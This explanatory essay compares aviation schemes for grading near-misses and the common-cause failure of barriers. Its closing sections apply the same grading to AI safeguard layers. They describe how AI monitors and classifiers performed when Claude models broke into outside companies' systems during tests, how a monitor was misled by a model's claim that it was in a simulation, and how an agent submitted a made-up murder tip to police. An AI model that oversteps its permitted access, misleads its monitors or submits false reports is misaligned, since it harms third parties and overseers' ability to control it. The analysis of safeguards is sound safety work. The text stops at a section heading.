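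The UK Airprox Board's *Airprox Report No 2025141* concerns a DA42, a light twin-engined aeroplane, returning from an aerial survey on 8 July 2025. It was at 2,500 feet in uncontrolled airspace, and a radar controller at Newquay in Cornwall was directing it towards the runway. The pilot looked up from the approach chart and saw an aircraft straight ahead at the same height, no more than ten seconds away. At 130 knots, the DA42 alone covers about 670 metres in ten seconds. The pilot disconnected the autopilot, turned steeply right, and passed close enough to see what the other pilot was wearing.

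The other aircraft was a hang-glider, probably a powered one. Its pilot never saw the DA42. The board went through the barriers:

- **The controller's awareness** was ineffective, because the hang-glider did not show on radar.
- **The pilots' awareness** was ineffective, because neither had any information about the other.
- **Electronic warning** was ineffective. The DA42 had a traffic warning system, but the system could not detect a hang-glider without a transponder.
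- **See-and-avoid** was partially effective, because one pilot saw the other aircraft late and the other pilot saw nothing.

Only see-and-avoid was left, and late action by one pilot had averted a likely collision. The board gave the event a B.

Nobody recorded the distance. The DA42 pilot estimated it at 500 metres, after the turn, but radar couldn't confirm this. A scheme based on distance alone would have had little evidence, but the board could still grade the event from the barriers. When the board has both kinds of evidence, a panel uses its judgement to combine them.

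The event would score 2500 under ERC if the analyst treats the sighting as luck, as ARMS did with the microlight, and 502 otherwise. The European code would be M1, also red, with late recovery as the stopping barrier and providence behind it. The British grade is one step below the top, presumably to give the stopping barrier some credit, since the pilot's turn did increase the separation.

### American and Australian grades

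The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs the country's air traffic control, grades runway incursions from A to D. A means a collision was narrowly avoided, B means there was a significant potential for collision, C means there was ample time or distance to avoid one, and D means the incursion had no immediate safety consequence. Assessors consider how close the aircraft came, their speed, the time available to react, any evasive action and the conditions.

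These letters mostly measure closeness in space and time. Suppose that in fog a controller happens to notice a truck on the runway and tells an arriving aircraft to go around while it is still two miles out. There was ample distance, so C seems right. An ERC analyst would ask what else could have revealed the truck and, if nothing could have, would grade the event as much more serious.

FAA panels have graded serious losses of separation in the air with a method close to the RAT. It scores separation, closing speed and controllability, so the grade includes both distance and barriers. The FAA also classes an event as a "near midair collision" if aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other or a crew reports what it considers a collision hazard, regardless of how many barriers remained.

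The Australian Defence scheme leaves distance out of the scoring. DASA, the Defence Aviation Safety Authority, published the current version in March 2025. Its "perceived risk level" is based on ERC's two questions, slightly reworded: what the "most negative credible consequence" was, and how effective the remaining risk controls were. The overall class is the highest of the classes for actual injury, actual damage and perceived risk. Perceived risk can't go above Class B, so an event in which only luck prevented a collision ranks below one that killed someone.

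The scheme can mislead analysts grading near-collisions, because it lists a mid-air collision as a catastrophic consequence but a *near* mid-air collision as a major one. If the remaining controls were "barely effective", an analyst who ends the scenario at the near miss will assign Class C, while one who continues it to a collision will assign Class B. Nisula's warning against ending the scenario before it reaches an accident applies here.

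### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter was flying south along the Potomac on the published Route 4, and the jet was circling to land on runway 33.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, examined what the authorities had known before the accident. Shortly before the final report came out, the board's chair gave a congressional committee the report's full analysis section, published as *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). Earlier figures come from a Missouri radio station's coverage of the NTSB's preliminary findings (KBIA, 2025). All the counts are of encounters between aeroplanes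 and helicopters.

| Data | Period | Threshold | Encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA automatic risk-detection data | October 2021 to December 2024 | Within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | 15,214 |
| The same data | The same | Under 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically | 85 |
| FAA radar data, helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 | January 2018 to February 2025 | 1,000 feet or less | 4,067 |
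| The same data | The same | 500 feet or less | 348 |

The first row works out at about 390 encounters a month, or one for every 62 commercial flights landing or taking off. The radar period includes the day of the accident, so the collision itself may be among the 348. (The NTSB also gives monthly averages of 65.6 and 5.6 for the two radar counts. Over the 86 months stated, they would be about 47 and 4.)

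Pilots also filed 85 reports of close calls with helicopters near the airport between February 2020 and October 2024. These are separate from the 85 in the table. TCAS issued instructions to climb or descend to crews within 10 nautical miles of the airport about 15 times a month. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, a group of tower controllers proposed moving or closing that part of Route 4, but the FAA did neither.

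The FAA's automatic system flags operations that may have been risky and sends them to reviewers. Between June 2022 and May 2025 it produced 874 reports for the area around the airport, and the reviewers classified none as a near midair collision. According to Homendy, the reviews were subjective and focused mostly on whether anyone had broken a rule.

That probably explains much of the result. Controllers around Washington relied heavily on visual separation, in which a pilot reports having the other aircraft in sight and takes responsibility for avoiding it. The usual radar minimum then does not apply, so two aircraft can pass very close together without any violation for a compliance reviewer to find.

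The NTSB concluded that several data sources had shown the collision risk before the accident, including on the approach to runway 33, but that limited access to the data and limited use of it had hindered action. The airline had a safety management system but couldn't see the FAA's proximity data. The Army did not monitor its helicopters' flight data or take part in the FAA's data-sharing programme. The FAA had the widest access, and the board found that it had missed multiple opportunities to identify the risk. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* includes the failure to review the available data in its statement of probable cause, along with the position of the route and overreliance on visual separation.

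### What a barrier rating might have shown

The NTSB did not apply ERC to the earlier encounters, so the rating that follows is an argument and not one of its findings.

Take an invented encounter from 2023. On a clear night, a helicopter on Route 4 passes 400 feet from a regional jet circling to runway 33. The helicopter pilot has told the controller that the jet is in sight. Both aircraft carry on, and nobody files a report. The credible accident is a mid-air collision, in the catastrophic row. For the column, the analyst would consider four possible barriers:

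1. **The route.** A helicopter at the 200-foot limit over the eastern shore would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glide path, and less if it strayed west. The FAA hadn't designed the routes to separate helicopters from aeroplanes, although some Army pilots thought it had.
2. **The controller.** The controller had passed responsibility to the pilot but could still step in, with help from an automatic conflict alert. Those alerts were so common that in the half hour before the accident one was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions.
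3. **TCAS.** The jet's system could announce "traffic", but it did not give descending aircraft an instruction to climb or descend below 900 feet above the ground. The airline trained its crews not to manoeuvre on the announcement alone.
4. **The helicopter pilot's eyes.** This was the main barrier, at night, against a background of city lights.

"Minimal" seems the fair answer, which gives an index of 502. An analyst who thought the sighting was luck would assign 2500. Both indexes are red, although nobody had broken a rule.

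The other schemes would have been less reliable. Under the European scheme, a jet of this size gets the letter S. If the analyst treats visual separation as situational awareness and assumes that the warnings, late recovery and providence remained, the sum is 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7, and the code is S4, yellow, with a value of 50. If the analyst instead treats the sighting as late recovery, the code is S1, red, with a value of 50,000.

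With the RAT, an investigator who accepted the pilot's report that the jet was in sight could score every barrier 0. Distance and closing speed would then decide the grade, and together they can add at most 15 points. The worst possible grade would be a C, and with fewer than 10 points the event would be recorded as having no safety effect.

### The hindsight objection

Visual separation is easier to grade as a minimal barrier now that it has failed than it would have been in 2023. The usual advice is to grade a barrier on its record, and this one had worked at the airport for years, through thousands of encounters without a collision. A grade of "limited", with an index of 102, would have looked reasonable. Some analysts would surely have chosen "effective", because the pilot had said the jet was in sight.

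That record is weaker than it looks, because most aircraft that pass close together would miss even if nobody were looking. A better measure would be how often pilots who reported traffic in sight were watching the right aircraft, but nobody seems to have counted that. An Army instructor told investigators about sometimes answering before seeing traffic that was far away and no immediate threat. On the night of the accident, the helicopter crew twice reported the jet in sight but, as far as the NTSB could tell, did not know they were about to hit it.

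Some of the evidence was also decades old. The NTSB cites 1991 modelling of two aircraft closing at 120 knots in daylight, in which the chance of spotting the other aircraft doesn't reach 85% until 12 seconds before impact. The controllers who wanted to move Route 4 had also identified the danger before the accident. Any rating has limits, though, because the people who rejected the controllers' proposals might have dismissed a red index too.

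The number of encounters is a harder problem. If analysts had rated all 390 a month as red, the safety office would have had to start 13 immediate investigations a day. It would soon have started choosing a milder column or ignoring red ratings. Many of those aircraft were most of a mile apart with plenty of time to react, so not every encounter needed a red rating, but somebody would have had to check which ones did.

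Distance is useful for that first step because the 85 closest encounters come to about two a month, few enough for an analyst to rate individually. Repeated ratings of 502 in one place would then be a reason to stop rating single events and assess the route itself with SIRA.

An airline couldn't have done this alone. It would have rated only the encounters that its own pilots reported or its own recorders captured, and helicopter operators often didn't know that their aircraft had set off an airliner's TCAS. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA define close encounters objectively and create a public database of where they happen. Such a database would have shown a cluster at the accident site. The database as recommended would record distances and locations but not who was responsible for separation at the time, so users still couldn't tell an encounter that a controller was managing from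 one that depended on a pilot seeing the other aircraft. Adding that field would largely fix the problem.

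## When remaining barriers can fail for the same reason

In Nisula's example of the crossed flight controls, the mechanics' check and the pilots' check each miss the fault one time in 100. Nisula multiplies the two figures to get one miss in 10,000, despite noting that both checks may fail for the same reasons.

Multiplying them is correct only if the checks fail independently. The general rule is

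P(both miss) = P(mechanics miss) × P(pilots miss, given that the mechanics missed).

Rausand's reliability lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures*, define two failures as independent if the second is equally likely whether or not the first has happened. Failures of the mechanics' and pilots' checks are probably not independent. If both groups only move the controls and see that nothing sticks, both will miss the fault, because crossed controls move freely.

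*Accident to the NICOLLIER HN700 registered F-PADB* (2026), from the French accident investigation agency BEA, describes a fatal accident at Blois in May 2022. A pilot worked on the roll controls of a small amateur-built aeroplane and then took off on a check flight. The aeroplane rolled left, tipped over and hit the ground. The pilot had fitted the cables wrongly, so moving the stick left raised the ailerons (the hinged surfaces that roll the aircraft) on both wings, when only the left one should have risen. Anyone who watched only the left wing would have seen the aileron move correctly.

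The pilot had worked alone and declined offers of help, so the same person was responsible for both the maintenance and the pre-flight check. According to the BEA, the lack of an independent inspection and insufficient checking of which way the controls moved may have contributed. It adds that checklists usually include a check that the controls move freely, but less often a check that they move in the right direction.

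A check can also miss a fault every time because it is done in the wrong place. Aviation Today (2001) reported on an Airbus A320 that left a hangar at Frankfurt after a mechanic had checked only the first officer's sidestick. That check could not reveal a fault on the captain's side, so its chance of missing one was 1 rather than 1 in 100.

### How much a shared cause adds

A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more barriers for the same reason. The usual way to estimate its effect is the beta-factor model, which needs only one extra number, the share of a barrier's failures that have a common cause. If each barrier fails with probability *p* and that share is *b*, both can fail in two ways:

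- The shared cause occurs and disables both, with probability *b* × *p*.
- Each fails separately for its own reasons, with probability (1 − *b*) × *p* for each barrier, and so ((1 − *b*) × *p*)² for the pair.

Adding the two gives

P(both fail) ≈ *b·p* + ((1 − *b*)·*p*)².

With *p* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.1, this is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011. The crossed controls would get past both checks about once in 925 times, eleven times as often as with Nisula's figure. SIRA's classes are a factor of ten apart, so the correction is large enough to move the result by one class.

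| Share of failures with a common cause (*b*) | Chance that both checks miss | Compared with independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 0.01 | about 1 in 5,000 | 2 times |
| 0.05 | about 1 in 1,700 | 6 times |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 925 | 11 times |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 200 | 50 times |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 100 times |

Even a share of 1% doubles the risk. Rausand reports that the method in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, gives shares between 1% and 10% for sensors and the devices that carry out the safety action, such as valves. The 10% used above is the top of this range for equipment. The range doesn't cover two people who learned the same incomplete way of testing a control, for whom a share of one half would not be surprising.

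Adding more barriers with the same weakness helps very little. A third check of the same kind would reduce the risk from about 1 in 925 to about 1 in 1,000, whereas treating the checks as independent would give one in a million. The shared cause keeps the risk from falling below *b* × *p*, however many checks of this kind an airline adds. A third check that also misses once in 100 times, but for entirely different reasons, would reduce the risk to about 1 in 92,500.

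Zio (2025), in lecture slides on dependent failures, gives a more extreme example. Fifteen components in parallel each fail with probability 0.2, so the chance that all fail independently is about 3 in 100 billion. But if they share a power supply that fails 1 time in 100,000, the system fails at least that often. Assuming independence therefore understates the chance of system failure by a factor of about 300,000, and nearly half of the components add almost no protection.

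The beta-factor model is crude. It assumes that the barriers are similar and that a shared cause disables all of them at once, but a real cause might disable only two of three. A mechanic's check and a pilot's check also differ more than two identical sensors do. The formula is better for showing how quickly the margin shrinks than for calculating a figure for a particular hangar.

### What a failed barrier says about the next

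In ERC, the analyst ignores barriers that have already failed and judges the rest. With shared causes, that rule can discard useful evidence.

Suppose the pilots do find the crossed controls before take-off and report them. The mechanics' check failed, so the analyst leaves it out. The pilots' check stopped the event, and the analyst grades it on its usual record of one miss in 100. But the relevant record is how often pilots miss a fault that the mechanics have already missed. With *b* = 0.1, dividing the chance that both miss by the chance that the mechanics miss gives

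0.00108 / 0.01 = 0.108, or about 1 in 9.

An analyst might reasonably rate a check that misses one time in 100 as "limited", which gives an index of 102 if the imagined accident is catastrophic. If the check misses one time in 9 and the only barrier after it is a very difficult recovery in the air, "minimal" fits better, which raises the index to 502. The analyst should still give the failed check no credit, but should ask why it failed before deciding how much to trust the next one.

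An analyst using ERC who judges the remaining barriers as a set can rate them as weaker if they share a weakness, but nothing in the method prompts the analyst to look for one.

### The same assumption in the European scheme

The European scheme has less room for judgement. It adds the barriers' weights, so each barrier cuts the risk by its own fixed factor, whatever happened to the others. This suggests that the scheme treats the barriers as failing independently, though the European Commission's regulation does not state this.

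The invented helicopter encounter near Washington shows how a shared cause of failure can change a score. On the milder reading, the encounter had 7 points, including one for late recovery, and the code S4, worth 50. But suppose late recovery also depended on the helicopter pilot seeing the jet. A pilot watching the wrong aircraft is unlikely to swerve away from the jet. Without the point for late recovery, the sum is 6 and the code is S3, worth 500.

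The scheme has no label for a barrier that remained but depended on another. An analyst has to either give the barrier full credit or remove its point by entering "failed assumed", even though it may have been in place.

### Accidents in which every part works

Analysts can account for a shared weakness in a barrier model by changing the probabilities. ICAO's criticism that ERC rests on a linear model is harder to address this way, because an accident in which every part worked as designed has no chain of failed barriers.

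ICAO's *Summary of Safety Risk Management Methodologies and Tools* (2025) describes several alternatives. One is STAMP, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes, which treats safety as a problem of control. An organisation has to keep its operations within certain limits, and an accident means control was inadequate somewhere, whether in the cockpit, in management or at the regulator. Analysts use STPA, a hazard analysis method based on this kind of model, to find unsafe interactions between components, including software and human operators, that may all be working. FRAM, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, starts with a model of how people do the work.

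For the crossed controls, a systems analyst might start with the requirement that no aircraft leaves the hangar unless every control surface moves the way the pilot commands. The analyst would then ask who enforces that requirement and how they would know if it was no longer being met, including whether the maintenance procedure mentions direction and whether the person moving the stick can see the surfaces. A check that almost always passes may also become quicker and more superficial over the years. Analysts using STAMP look for such gradual changes, while a list of barriers would still show the check as present.

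The criticism fits the encounters near Washington better. Visual separation was permitted, and TCAS was working as designed. An analyst using ERC can identify the remaining barriers as weak, but the method doesn't direct the analyst to the route's designers or the FAA's reviewers. A systems analyst would treat the FAA's reviews as part of the control system and ask why they had not led anyone to move the route.

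According to ICAO's summary, STPA found every accident scenario that older methods found in comparisons, and many more, at much lower cost, but the summary gives no figures. The older methods were fault trees and similar techniques for analysing a system in depth, not quick ways of sorting reports, so the comparisons don't show that STPA could replace ERC.

According to the summary, investigators of an earlier Black Hawk accident, in which American fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq in 1994, identified 130 factors. Some accident investigators have complained that CAST, the related method for investigating accidents, produces too much information about causes. That much information may be useful in a major investigation, but an airline with thousands of reports a year can't look for 130 factors in each one.

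### How far the first-screen reply goes

The main defense of ERC is that it is only a first step, as ICAO itself says. ICAO describes the method as simple and pragmatic, and considers its results good enough for decisions such as whether to investigate an event. The matrix doesn't make the final decision, so an analyst can investigate a green event that looks odd. An investigator who takes over a red event can use STAMP or another method.

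The reply is convincing for events that lead to further investigation. If an analyst rates the near-overrun as red, it hardly matters that the barrier model was too simple, because investigators will examine the brakes, the maintenance and the organisation anyway.

A failure in one barrier usually makes failures in others more likely, so an analyst who assumes the barriers are independent will tend to rate events too low. Dependence occasionally helps, as in Rausand's example of two machines that heat each other, where one runs better while the other is switched off for repair. But an event with three barriers that share a weakness may look well protected, get a mild rating and go into the database without the investigation that could have corrected the mistake. The analyst therefore has to look for shared weaknesses during the first rating, in the few minutes available for it.

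### Checks for a shared weakness

Engineers have formal checklists for assessing whether barriers can fail for the same reason. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat describe the one in IEC 61508, which has 37 scored questions about eight kinds of defence and produces a value for the beta factor. That is too long for rating a single report. Rausand offers a simpler approach, treating the search for factors that link failures as a search for similarities, such as the same design, software, staff, procedures or location. Five questions cover many of these similarities for an airline's first rating.

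1. **Do the barriers depend on the same sensor or signal?** Two pressure sensors on one pipe connection both fail if solids block it. In the near-collision at Newquay, a missing transponder probably explains why neither the controller's radar nor the aeroplane's warning system detected the hang-glider.
2. **Does the same person operate or check both?** At Blois, one person fitted the cables and carried out the pre-flight check. A mechanic who inspects the job again an hour later is likely to repeat the original misunderstanding.
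3. **Do they rest on the same assumption?** Two pilots can calculate the take-off speeds separately and agree exactly, but if both took the aircraft's weight from the same wrong load sheet, their agreement proves nothing about the weight.
4. **Did the same people maintain them, in the same way?** Different designs don't settle this. The NRC notes that redundant components of significantly different design are still likely to share an environment and maintenance practices. A shared cause can also disable the duplicated parts within a single barrier, as Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, point out. An aircraft's separate hydraulic systems would give much less protection if somebody had filled them all with the same contaminated fluid.
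5. **Would the same time pressure affect them?** If an aircraft is two hours late, the mechanic wants to release it and the crew want to leave. Both may shorten their checks on the same day, even if they have never met.

An analyst who answers "yes" to any of these can rate the event twice instead of estimating *b*, first treating the barriers as separate and then merging the linked ones into a single barrier as strong as the strongest of them. For the two control checks, the first assumption gives one miss in 10,000 and the second gives one in 100, and the true figure probably lies between them. The shared weakness affects the rating only if the two versions fall in different columns, in which case the harsher one is the safer choice until somebody finds out how people actually carry out the checks.

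## Rating an AI output: one last filter against several layers

Several barriers also stand between an AI system and the harm it could do, so an analyst can grade its near misses with the same two questions. A language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, produces text. When the model works as an agent, other software carries out some of that text as commands. Developers add barriers called safeguard layers, such as training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, a filter that checks its output, or a person who approves its actions.

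ICAO classes ERC as a reactive method, so it needs an event to work on, and a blocked output counts as one.

In an invented example, a hospital uses an agent to adjust its infusion pumps, which feed drugs into patients' veins. The agent issues a command that multiplies the dose on every pump in a ward by ten. The credible accident is the death of several patients, which belongs in the catastrophic row. If the command had gone to a single pump, the credible accident would have been one death, which belongs in the "major" row. This command is easier to rate than a dangerous answer to a question, because nobody has to read it, believe it and act on it before it does harm.

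The answer to question 2 depends on which safeguard layers remained.

### A real set of layers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides monitoring of the company's internal use of its models into "asynchronous monitoring" and "blocking interventions". A blocking layer acts before a command runs, while an asynchronous monitor checks the record afterwards, so it can prevent an accident only if the accident takes longer to develop than the monitor takes to raise the alarm. An asynchronous monitor would not help the patients on the ward, but it might count as a barrier against a data theft that lasted weeks.

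The table lists six layers that Anthropic has described. They don't all protect the same system. Auto mode, for example, is part of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, while the escape monitor covers internal testing.

| Layer | What it covers | What follows when it works |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training | Everything the model does | The model refuses or stops |
| Sandbox | Connections out of a closed test environment | The connection fails |
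| Cyber classifiers | Each turn of a session, for signs of hacking | The session can end after one flagged turn |
| Auto-mode classifier | Each proposed action that no rule already allows | The action doesn't run, but the model can try something else |
| Live escape monitor | Attempts to probe or leave a test environment | The action doesn't run, the task ends and a human gets an alert |
| Offline monitor | Stored transcripts | Someone can investigate later |

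A classifier here is a program that sorts text or actions into allowed and forbidden. The description of the escape monitor comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

There are some figures on how these layers perform on real misbehaviour. In 2026, Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during security tests that the testers believed were cut off from the internet. The tests ran without the usual cyber safeguards. In a September assessment, Anthropic used the transcripts of three of these incidents to check what several layers would have done.

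| Layer | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, share of turns flagged | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Auto-mode classifier, share of actions denied | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor, share of actions flagged | About 1% | About 50% during the attack | No share given, but it would have flagged the incident |

These are flag rates within three known incidents, so they don't show how often a layer would miss an attack altogether or block legitimate work. Anthropic leaves the cyber classifiers and auto mode out of security tests because they flag so much, so false alarms are clearly a problem for those two layers.

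The effect of a flag rate on safety also depends on what the layer does after a flag. The cyber classifiers end a session after one flagged turn. If they flagged each turn independently with a probability of 40%, all ten turns of a ten-turn session would get through only about 0.6% of the time. Auto mode denies the flagged action but lets the model continue, and it asks the user for approval only after three denials in a row. If denials were also independent, any three consecutive actions would all be denied 29% of the time at a denial rate of 66%, but only about once in 2,900 times at a rate of 7%. Real flags probably cluster, so these figures are only rough.

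The gap between 66% and 7% is a reason not to give a filter one grade for all purposes. Anthropic suggests that the research model's attack looked unusually like an ordinary exercise, and Anthropic had instructed the classifier not to block the intended activities of such exercises. An analyst should therefore grade a layer on its record with the kind of output in question, if such a record exists.

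### "Stopped by several layers"

When layers work in series, only one of them can block a given output, so it is wrong to describe the output as "stopped by several layers", as people sometimes do. Each layer receives only what the previous ones let through. Any layers before the one that blocked the output missed it, and any layers after it never processed it.

The phrase can make sense in two other situations. In the first, filters run in parallel on the same output, and several may flag it. In the second, an agent tries again after a block, and different layers stop different attempts. Each attempt is then a separate event with its own remaining barriers.

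The hospital's log might record only that "the output filter blocked the command". To support a rating, the log also needs to show which layers the command had already passed and which remained after the filter.

### Four ratings of one command

The ratings below are original applications of the ARMS rules. Neither the ARMS group nor Anthropic assigned them.

| What happened | Column | Every pump in the ward (catastrophic) | One pump (major) |
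|---|---|---|---|
| A. Every earlier layer missed the command and the last filter blocked it | Minimal, or limited if the filter is strong | 502 or 102 | 101 or 21 |
| B. The first filter blocked it, with three working layers behind | Effective | 50 | 10 |
| C. Three filters built on the same model all flagged it | Limited, or minimal if that model is poor at this task | 102 or 502 | 21 or 101 |
| D. Nothing stopped it, and chance prevented harm | Not effective | 2500 | 500 |

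**Only the last filter stopped the command from reaching the pumps.** The model's training and two earlier filters had failed to stop it, so the last filter is the only barrier left to grade. In service, this filter receives only commands that got past everything else, which are likely to be harder to recognise. The developer probably tested it on all sorts of dangerous commands, including obvious ones. If it misses 1 in 100 in those tests but 1 in 10 in service, "minimal" is a better grade than the "limited" that the test result would suggest. It seems fair to enter 502 unless somebody has measured the filter on outputs that the earlier layers missed.

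**The first filter blocked it.** The command would still have had to pass a second filter, a pharmacist who approves large changes, and a dose limit inside each pump. The analyst counts all four barriers and chooses "effective". If each barrier misses 1 command in 10 and they fail independently, the command would have reached the patients once in 10,000 times. With only the last filter left, and the same miss rate, it would have reached them once in 10 times. The risk differs by a factor of 1,000 between the two cases but the index differs by only a factor of 10, the same distortion as with the cigarette reports.

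The pharmacist and the dose limit probably help more than another filter would. A dose limit applies however convincing the command looks, provided the agent can't change the limit.

**Chance prevented harm.** The command ran, but the ward was closed for cleaning and no patient was connected to a pump. The closure wasn't meant to protect patients from the agent, so it isn't a barrier. The index is 2500.

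All but the last of these events would look alike in a count of harmful outputs blocked. The ratings separate them, and sometimes rank an event higher even though it could have caused only a milder accident. The single-pump command that reached a weak last filter scores 101, twice as much as the ward-wide command that the first filter caught. A developer who has time to investigate only one should choose the single-pump command, because nearly everything that protected that patient had failed.

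### Three filters built on the same model

Three filters that run side by side and all flag the command seem to offer excellent protection, because if one had missed it, the other two would still have blocked it. An analyst who treats them as separate barriers will choose "effective" and enter 50.

But filters built on the same model are likely to miss the same things. If each misses 1 command in 100 and half of those misses have a common cause, the beta-factor formula implies that about 1 command in 200 would get past all three. The three flags mostly show that this command was easy to recognise. Counting the filters as one strong barrier gives a rating of "limited" and a score of 102, which is safer to use until somebody tests how much the filters differ.

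The share of one half is a guess, but research suggests that models have a good deal in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so the main measure was how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. With four possible answers, two models that picked a wrong one at random would agree a third of the time.

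The researchers found that errors were correlated, and substantially more so between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Correlation was also higher between more accurate models. Two other measures gave similar results: the overall rate of agreement, and the rate of agreement when either model was wrong. A weakness of the main measure is that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and better models may give those answers for that reason. The paper also discusses a measure by Goel and colleagues (2025) that accounts for agreement on correct answers and the probabilities that models assign to their answers.

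Filters built on the same model are an extreme case of shared architecture. Buying the second filter from another company should help, but perhaps less than one would hope, because the best models also tend to make mistakes on the same inputs.

The results don't translate directly into a miss rate for filters. A filter that can only block or allow a command has just one way to miss a dangerous one, so two filters that both miss it always give the same wrong answer. The hospital needs to know how often the second filter misses a command that the first has missed, which it could measure by running both on the same set of dangerous commands. Suppose there are 1,000 commands and each filter misses 50. If the misses were independent, the filters would share two or three. If they share 30, the second filter misses 60% of the commands that get past the first, so it adds far less protection than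 an independent filter would.

Layers can also share a weakness because they take in the same misleading information. Anthropic's offline monitor, which uses Claude Opus 4.8, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions while the model was attacking real systems. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the environment was a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Two barriers, the model's restraint and the monitor, had failed while the same false claim was present.

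Hiding the reasoning from the monitor wouldn't solve the problem in general. In the research model's incident, the actions alone did not trigger a flag, and the monitor reacted only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. A monitor that sees the reasoning and one that doesn't would probably have less in common than two copies of either.

### Replaying a blocked output

An airline can't repeat the near-overrun with the same wind and the same weak brakes to find out what else might have stopped the aircraft. An AI developer can often do something close to this. The hospital's developer could take the command that the first filter blocked and run it through the layers that never received it:

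1. Save the command together with the instructions, the earlier conversation and anything else the later layers would have received.
2. Disconnect the pumps, or replace them with a simulation, so that nothing happens if a layer lets the command through.
3. Run the command through each untried layer separately, using the version that was in service that night.
4. Repeat the test with small changes to the command.

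In the European scheme's terms, the third step can change a barrier from "remaining assumed" to "remaining known", or show that it would have failed. If the second filter lets the command through and the pharmacist was off duty, two barriers remained instead of four, and the rating "effective" may no longer be right.

The fourth step is needed because software fails differently from most aircraft equipment. TCAS might fail to resolve an encounter for many reasons that vary with the circumstances. Many filters, however, give the same answer every time they receive the same text, so a single replay gives a yes or no, not a rate. A filter that blocks the exact command but misses most close variants of it was a weak barrier that happened to work. Varying the command stretches the idea of event-based risk slightly, much as Nisula's exception for the load-sheet error does.

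Human layers are harder to replay because a pharmacist who knows that a command is a test will examine it more carefully than usual. The hospital could instead mix a few old commands into the ordinary queue, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching a pump if the pharmacist approves them.

Anthropic's tests on the incident transcripts show why the setting also matters. When the researchers gave the cyber classifiers the full transcripts, every one triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), probably because the opening instructions described a hacking exercise. That result shows little about whether the classifiers can recognise a real attack, so the researchers also scored the actions without the instructions. The second test produced the figure of over 40%.

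Replaying a fixed transcript also can't show how an agent would respond to a block, which may change its behavior. The researchers let the models continue from the point where auto mode would have denied an action. Mythos 5 often tried similar actions, and the classifier blocked it again. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company and went back to gathering information. The research model rarely tried to continue, but 93% of its actions were allowed, so it would seldom have needed to. Anthropic describes these trials as limited.

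A replay can also measure how reliable the stopping barrier was. The research model stopped its own attack when it recognised that its target was real. When Anthropic restarted the model from the moment before it backed away, it stopped again in only about 5.5% of the trials. The figure is approximate because a simulation supplied the responses from outside systems, but at such a low rate, the original stop was closer to luck than to reliable protection from the model's training.

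Stored transcripts also help developers find events that nobody reported, much as flight data monitoring does for airlines. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that contained a fourth break-in. It then widened the search to about 481 million, used an automatic scan to pick out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and had Claude review those. The wider search found no further case as serious.

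### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. It had been told to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The model left the name and contact fields empty and wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page contained no description of the killer, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out.

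The police flagged the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the homicide investigators. Officials did not explain why it went to spam. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days later, and, according to the department, told the police on 7 October. The department called the delay "unacceptable".

ERC's rows refer to deaths, injuries and damage, so they don't fit a false tip well. On a strict reading, an investigator's wasted afternoon belongs in the bottom row, with an index of 1. That rating ignores the distress to a victim's family if the police followed a false lead, and it seems fairer to treat such harm as equivalent to a minor injury.

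For question 2, the model's training did not prevent the submission, the instructions had a gap, and no filter blocked the form. The remaining barriers were the spam flag and then the investigators' judgement of an anonymous and very vague tip. Anthropic had no control over either and no evidence of how often the police catch such submissions. "Minimal" seems right, which gives an index of 20. An analyst with more confidence in the investigators could choose "limited", which gives an index of 4.

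In a worse accident, the police might have stopped an innocent person because of the tip, and the encounter might have ended in a death. That outcome belongs in the major row, but the barriers against it were effective, because the tip identified nobody and investigators would have needed much more evidence before making an arrest. Its index is therefore 10, which is lower than the milder accident's 20, so the rating is 20.

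Anthropic's discovery of the tip doesn't count as a remaining barrier, because a detective could have acted on the tip long before then. The 72 days therefore don't affect the index, although the police objected to them most. They matter more for the continuing problem of agents submitting forms on live websites without supervision, which an analyst would assess with SIRA.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with several other kinds of unintended action and says that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". A low index is consistent with that. Bot Mutiny reports that the company has also built tools that blocked all of the described cases in testing. This test is also a replay, but a fairly easy one to pass because the developers already knew the cases. A harder test would use cases they had not seen.

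### The security tests that were connected to the internet

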